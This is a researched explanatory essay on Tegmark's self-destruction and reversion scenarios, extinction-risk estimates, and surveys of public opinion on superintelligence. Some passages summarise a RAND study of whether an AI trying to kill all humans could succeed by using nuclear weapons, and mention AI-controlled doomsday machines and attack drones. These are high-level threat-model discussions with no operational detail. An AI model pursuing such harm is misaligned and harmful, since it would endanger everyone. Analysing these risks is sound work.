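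That is a fair reason for caution, but newly studied effects don't always make things worse. In *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied damage to the ozone layer, which Tegmark does not discuss. A regional war could cause up to 75,000 extra deaths from skin cancer over a century. A war between the United States and Russia would destroy much more ozone, but its smoke would block so much sunlight at first that skin cancer deaths would fall slightly. The harm to crops and wild plants, which could matter far more for survival, is still unquantified.

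In 2025, a team at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined whether an AI that was trying to kill everyone could succeed. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even if the AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. People live in too many places, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. If a deliberate attempt at extinction would probably fail, an accidental war should be even less likely to cause it.

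### Weapons built to kill everyone

Tegmark therefore considers weapons that would make extinction easier. The first is a doomsday device, a machine that would automatically kill all of humanity in response to any attack. The RAND strategist Herman Kahn introduced the idea in 1960. The device is meant to deter attacks, and Tegmark notes that it could be cheaper than an ordinary arsenal because its bombs would never need to travel. The physicist Leo Szilard had already warned in 1950 that bombs designed to spread intense, lasting radioactivity might kill everyone on Earth.

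A doomsday device would connect the two halves of Tegmark's argument, because somebody would build it on purpose but a false alarm could set it off. But Kahn described it largely to show what was wrong with it, since no sensible government would want a deterrent it couldn't control. No country is known to have built one. The closest real system is probably the Soviet Union's Perimeter, designed to pass on the order to retaliate if an attack killed the leadership. It kept human officers involved, and its target was the enemy, not the whole species. An earlier RAND paper, summarised in ScienceBlog's *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability*, also described AI-controlled doomsday machines as unlikely, and treated the possibility that AI would encourage leaders to take terrible risks themselves as a greater concern.

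The second possibility, and the most credible of the three weapons, is a designed disease that spreads around the world before anyone notices it. Vermeer and his colleagues judged pandemics a plausible extinction threat, though a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves. Biological weapons programmes have had accidents. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. But an accident could cause extinction only if somebody had first made a pathogen capable of it.

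Tegmark's third example uses fairly simple AI. A superpower builds billions of tiny attack drones that kill anyone who isn't wearing its electronic tag, which is meant to protect its own citizens and allies. A rival does the same with a different tag. When war breaks out by accident, everyone dies because nobody is wearing both tags.

The drone scenario is Tegmark's clearest illustration of omnicide that nobody wants, but also his least realistic. Both governments would have to decide in advance to kill every neutral person on Earth. The drones would have to reach people in bunkers, submarines and remote valleys, and keep working after the factories and power stations that supported them had stopped. Vermeer makes a similar point about AI, that killing the last survivors would take continued effort after society had collapsed.

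Tegmark concludes that "nobody wanting it isn't necessarily enough to prevent it". The near misses support this strongly for nuclear war, but much less for extinction, because the catastrophe most likely to happen by accident would probably leave survivors and, as far as anyone knows, nobody has built the weapons that might kill everyone. Vermeer goes further and says that none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. However, his team did not study a world in which governments had already built doomsday devices, where Tegmark's case would be much stronger.

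### Estimates of the risk

In Conn's summary of the scenario, climate change might fuel nuclear or biological disaster, and Tegmark doesn't treat it as a separate route to extinction. This seems right. Vermeer's team concluded that ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, since people could move as far as the poles, although deliberate mass production of much stronger greenhouse gases might. Warming could still make war more likely by displacing people and damaging harvests.

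Tegmark gives no overall probability for Self-destruction. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, who co-wrote the study of natural risk, estimated the risks for the following century. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes. These are one philosopher's judgements, but the ranking fits the rest of the evidence. A designed disease is more likely than nuclear war to reach everyone, although nuclear war is easier to start by accident.

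Forecasters disagree widely about the risk of extinction. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median specialist put the chance that an engineered disease would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 1%. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.01%. For nuclear war, the figures were about 0.5% and 0.07%. Vermeer doubts that such estimates are much use for policy, and the hundredfold disagreement about engineered disease lends him some support. The estimates also include extinction after superintelligence arrives. If superintelligence arrives in the next few decades, the chance of Self-destruction is lower than these figures, because there is less time for it to happen.

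## What the Future of Life Institute's survey asked and found

Tegmark wanted his readers to join the debate about which future to aim for, and in August 2017 the Future of Life Institute opened an online survey that anyone could answer to go with the book. The institute posted results for the first 14,866 respondents, including which of the twelve scenarios they preferred.

That breakdown is a chart, and the surrounding text gives no figures. We searched for the percentages elsewhere and found none, so we cannot say what share of respondents chose Reversion, Self-destruction or any of the other ten scenarios.

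### The questions

The results page covers these questions:

- When, if ever, will AI outperform humans at all intellectual tasks, and will that be a good thing?
- Do you want superintelligence to exist?
- If it arrives, who should be in control?
- If you get an AI helper one day, do you want it to be conscious, meaning that it has subjective experience?
- What should a future civilisation strive for?
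- Do you want life to spread into the cosmos?
- Which of the twelve scenarios do you prefer?

Only the first question is about what respondents expect to happen. They choose among the scenarios based on what they want, so even a large vote for Self-destruction would not mean they thought it likely. Someone who expects a nuclear war to kill everyone would presumably still vote for something else.

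Several of these questions repeat ones Tegmark asks readers at the start of his fifth chapter, but the results page does not include his question about whether humans should survive in their present form. Answers to it would have helped interpret the votes for Self-destruction, because a person who chose extinction in one question and survival in another was probably not serious.

### Who answered

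The survey mostly reached people who were already interested in the book or the institute. Kumar (2017), in *FLI August, 2017 Newsletter*, invited the institute's subscribers to take it and listed the results page among the month's most popular articles. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2017 Annual Report* (2018) describes "high engagement from our readers" and reports that the survey drew over 50,000 people in 2017. That figure probably includes visitors who looked at the results without answering, so dividing 14,866 by 50,000 would not give a response rate.

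The survey's nearly 15,000 answers did not come from a random sample, and a large opt-in survey can be just as biased as a small one. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points, but that margin only covers chance variation in who is sampled. Suppose 5% of the public favours some scenario, and those people are three times as likely as everyone else to take the survey. The scenario would then get about 14% of the votes, however many people answered.

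It is also unclear which population the respondents could represent, because people in any country could take part and the institute offered the results page in Chinese, French, German, Japanese and Russian as well as English. The results describe only the people who answered, but they are still of some interest because many of those people had probably thought about the subject more than most.

### What a vote for Reversion or Self-destruction could mean

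The institute referred people to Conn's one-line summaries for a quick description of each scenario and to the book for the details. The summary of Reversion mentions a "pre-technological society in the style of the Amish" but not the pandemic. A respondent who had read only the summary might therefore vote for a quiet life on a farm, while one who had read the chapter would also be voting for the killing that comes with it, and the results don't distinguish between these votes.

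Some people might also have voted for Reversion because they opposed superintelligence and had no better option. Apart from Reversion and Self-destruction, the only scenarios without a superintelligence are Egalitarian utopia and 1984. Nobody could choose a society much like today's that never builds superintelligence, although this is close to what Tegmark now campaigns for. People who wanted that would have had to split their votes among scenarios they partly disliked. Even if Reversion got a very low share, we could therefore infer little about how many respondents opposed superintelligence.

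Votes for Self-destruction are harder still to interpret. Some people sincerely believe that human extinction would be good, for example because it would end the suffering that humans cause to animals. Others might prefer extinction to life under a machine or a dictator. But because the survey was online and anonymous, some respondents may have chosen "Self-destruction" as a joke, or mistakenly picked the future they expected rather than the one they wanted. Ordinary polls get strange answers too. In 2013, 4% of American voters told Public Policy Polling that shape-shifting reptilian people control the world. A few per cent of the vote for Self-destruction would therefore be weak evidence that anybody wanted it.

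### What Americans thought in 2018

The best contemporary comparison is a survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, published in 2019 by the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford. The polling company YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults for them in June 2018, less than a year after Tegmark's book came out.

Zhang and Dafoe asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. This is closer to AGI than to superintelligence. *High-level machine intelligence*, the chapter on the subject in the Center for the Governance of AI's report, states that 31% of Americans supported developing it, 27% opposed it, 29% were neutral and 12% didn't know.

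People were somewhat gloomier about the result. 27% expected the overall impact on humanity to be good in the long run and 34% expected it to be bad, including 12% who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". That answer is closer to Tegmark's Conquerors scenario than to Self-destruction.

The same chapter reports that men, people with high incomes and people with programming experience were more likely to support high-level machine intelligence, so self-selection probably matters for this subject. If Tegmark's readers included unusually many such people, the institute's survey would have overstated the public's enthusiasm. But people who follow an organisation that warns about AI may be unusually worried about it, and we don't know which effect was larger.

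Zhang and Dafoe also asked about other global risks, including the dangers behind Self-destruction. Each respondent saw five risks from a list of fifteen, so between 573 and 666 people assessed each of the four below. The figures come from the Center for the Governance of AI's *Topline questionnaire*, which gives the exact wording of every question.

| Risk | Gave it at least a 60% chance of happening within ten years | Thought the impact would be catastrophic |
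|---|---|---|
| Use of weapons of mass destruction, killing large numbers of people | 33% | 38% |
| Widespread harm from synthetic biology, such as genetic engineering | 26% | 11% |
| Continued failure to address climate change | 45% | 14% |
| Widespread harm from AI | 28% | 15% |

In 2018, far more Americans expected a catastrophe from weapons than from AI, if either danger came about. They seem to have worried less about synthetic biology than specialists in extinction risk do, though the comparison is imperfect because the item on weapons included biological ones. The second question was also about harm to "several countries or industries", which is far less severe than extinction. The answers show that people took the dangers involved in Self-destruction seriously, but not how many thought humanity might die out.

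### More recent polls

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), a study based on surveys of US adults, found that by 2023 respondents typically expected superintelligence in five years. They also expected human-level AI in five years but AGI in only two, although many people use "human-level AI" and "AGI" to mean nearly the same thing. Small changes in wording can evidently change the answers considerably. Many respondents also seem to have had no settled idea of what the terms meant, which would be a problem for any poll that used Tegmark's scenarios.

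The Future of Life Institute commissioned a more direct poll of 2,000 US adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the institute reported that 64% opposed building superhuman AI, either permanently or until someone had proved it safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it developed "as quickly as possible".

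On expert-level AI, 17% of respondents said that nobody should ever develop it, and 40% wanted development halted until it was proven safe and controllable. On AI development in general, 73% favoured a slow and heavily regulated approach, and 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. About half expected superhuman AI within five years.

The institute has an obvious interest in these results. It published them on 19 October 2025, three days before it launched its call to prohibit superintelligence, and the cautious answer resembles the call's condition for lifting the ban. The headline of Hardin's press release for the campaign includes the claim that a poll "Shows Americans Don't Want It". The 64% figure does not support this unqualified claim, because it includes people who would accept superhuman AI once it was proved safe.

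Still, polls by organisations without a stake in the campaign also found concern about AI. The institute cites a Quinnipiac University poll from April 2025 in which 69% of respondents said that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. In a YouGov poll the month before, 37% were concerned that AI could end the human race. These results make it hard to dismiss the institute's findings as a product of its wording, although neither poll measured support for a ban on superintelligence.

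### What the polls can and cannot be compared on

In 2018, 27% opposed high-level machine intelligence, and in 2025, 57% wanted expert-level AI halted or never built. These figures don't show that opposition doubled, because the two questions offered different choices. Someone who "somewhat supported" the technology in 2018 could consistently say in 2025 that developers should wait until it was safe. Most Americans already wanted caution in 2018, when 84% of those asked agreed that AI requires careful management. Opinion may well have hardened since then, but we can't determine by how much from these two polls.

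The institute's reader survey could be compared with these polls on whether people want superintelligence, although its respondents chose to take part and the definitions differ. None of the polls offered the twelve scenarios, so the comparison can't extend to them.

Opposing superintelligence is not the same as voting for Reversion. Most people who oppose it presumably want to keep their phones and hospitals. In the 2018 survey, only 22% opposed developing AI of any kind, and giving up nearly all technology developed since the early Middle Ages is a much bigger step. Probably only a minority wanted to go that far, though someone forced to choose among Tegmark's twelve futures might pick Reversion without wanting it.

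A better poll of the scenarios would not be hard to design. Pollsters could take a random sample and ask people to rank all twelve futures, so that second choices counted too, and then ask separately how likely each one was. They could also randomly assign respondents to read different versions of a text, as Zhang and Dafoe did for other questions. Half the sample would read the one-line summary of Reversion, and the other half a version that included the pandemic. The difference between the two groups would show how much of Reversion's appeal depends on not knowing about the killing.
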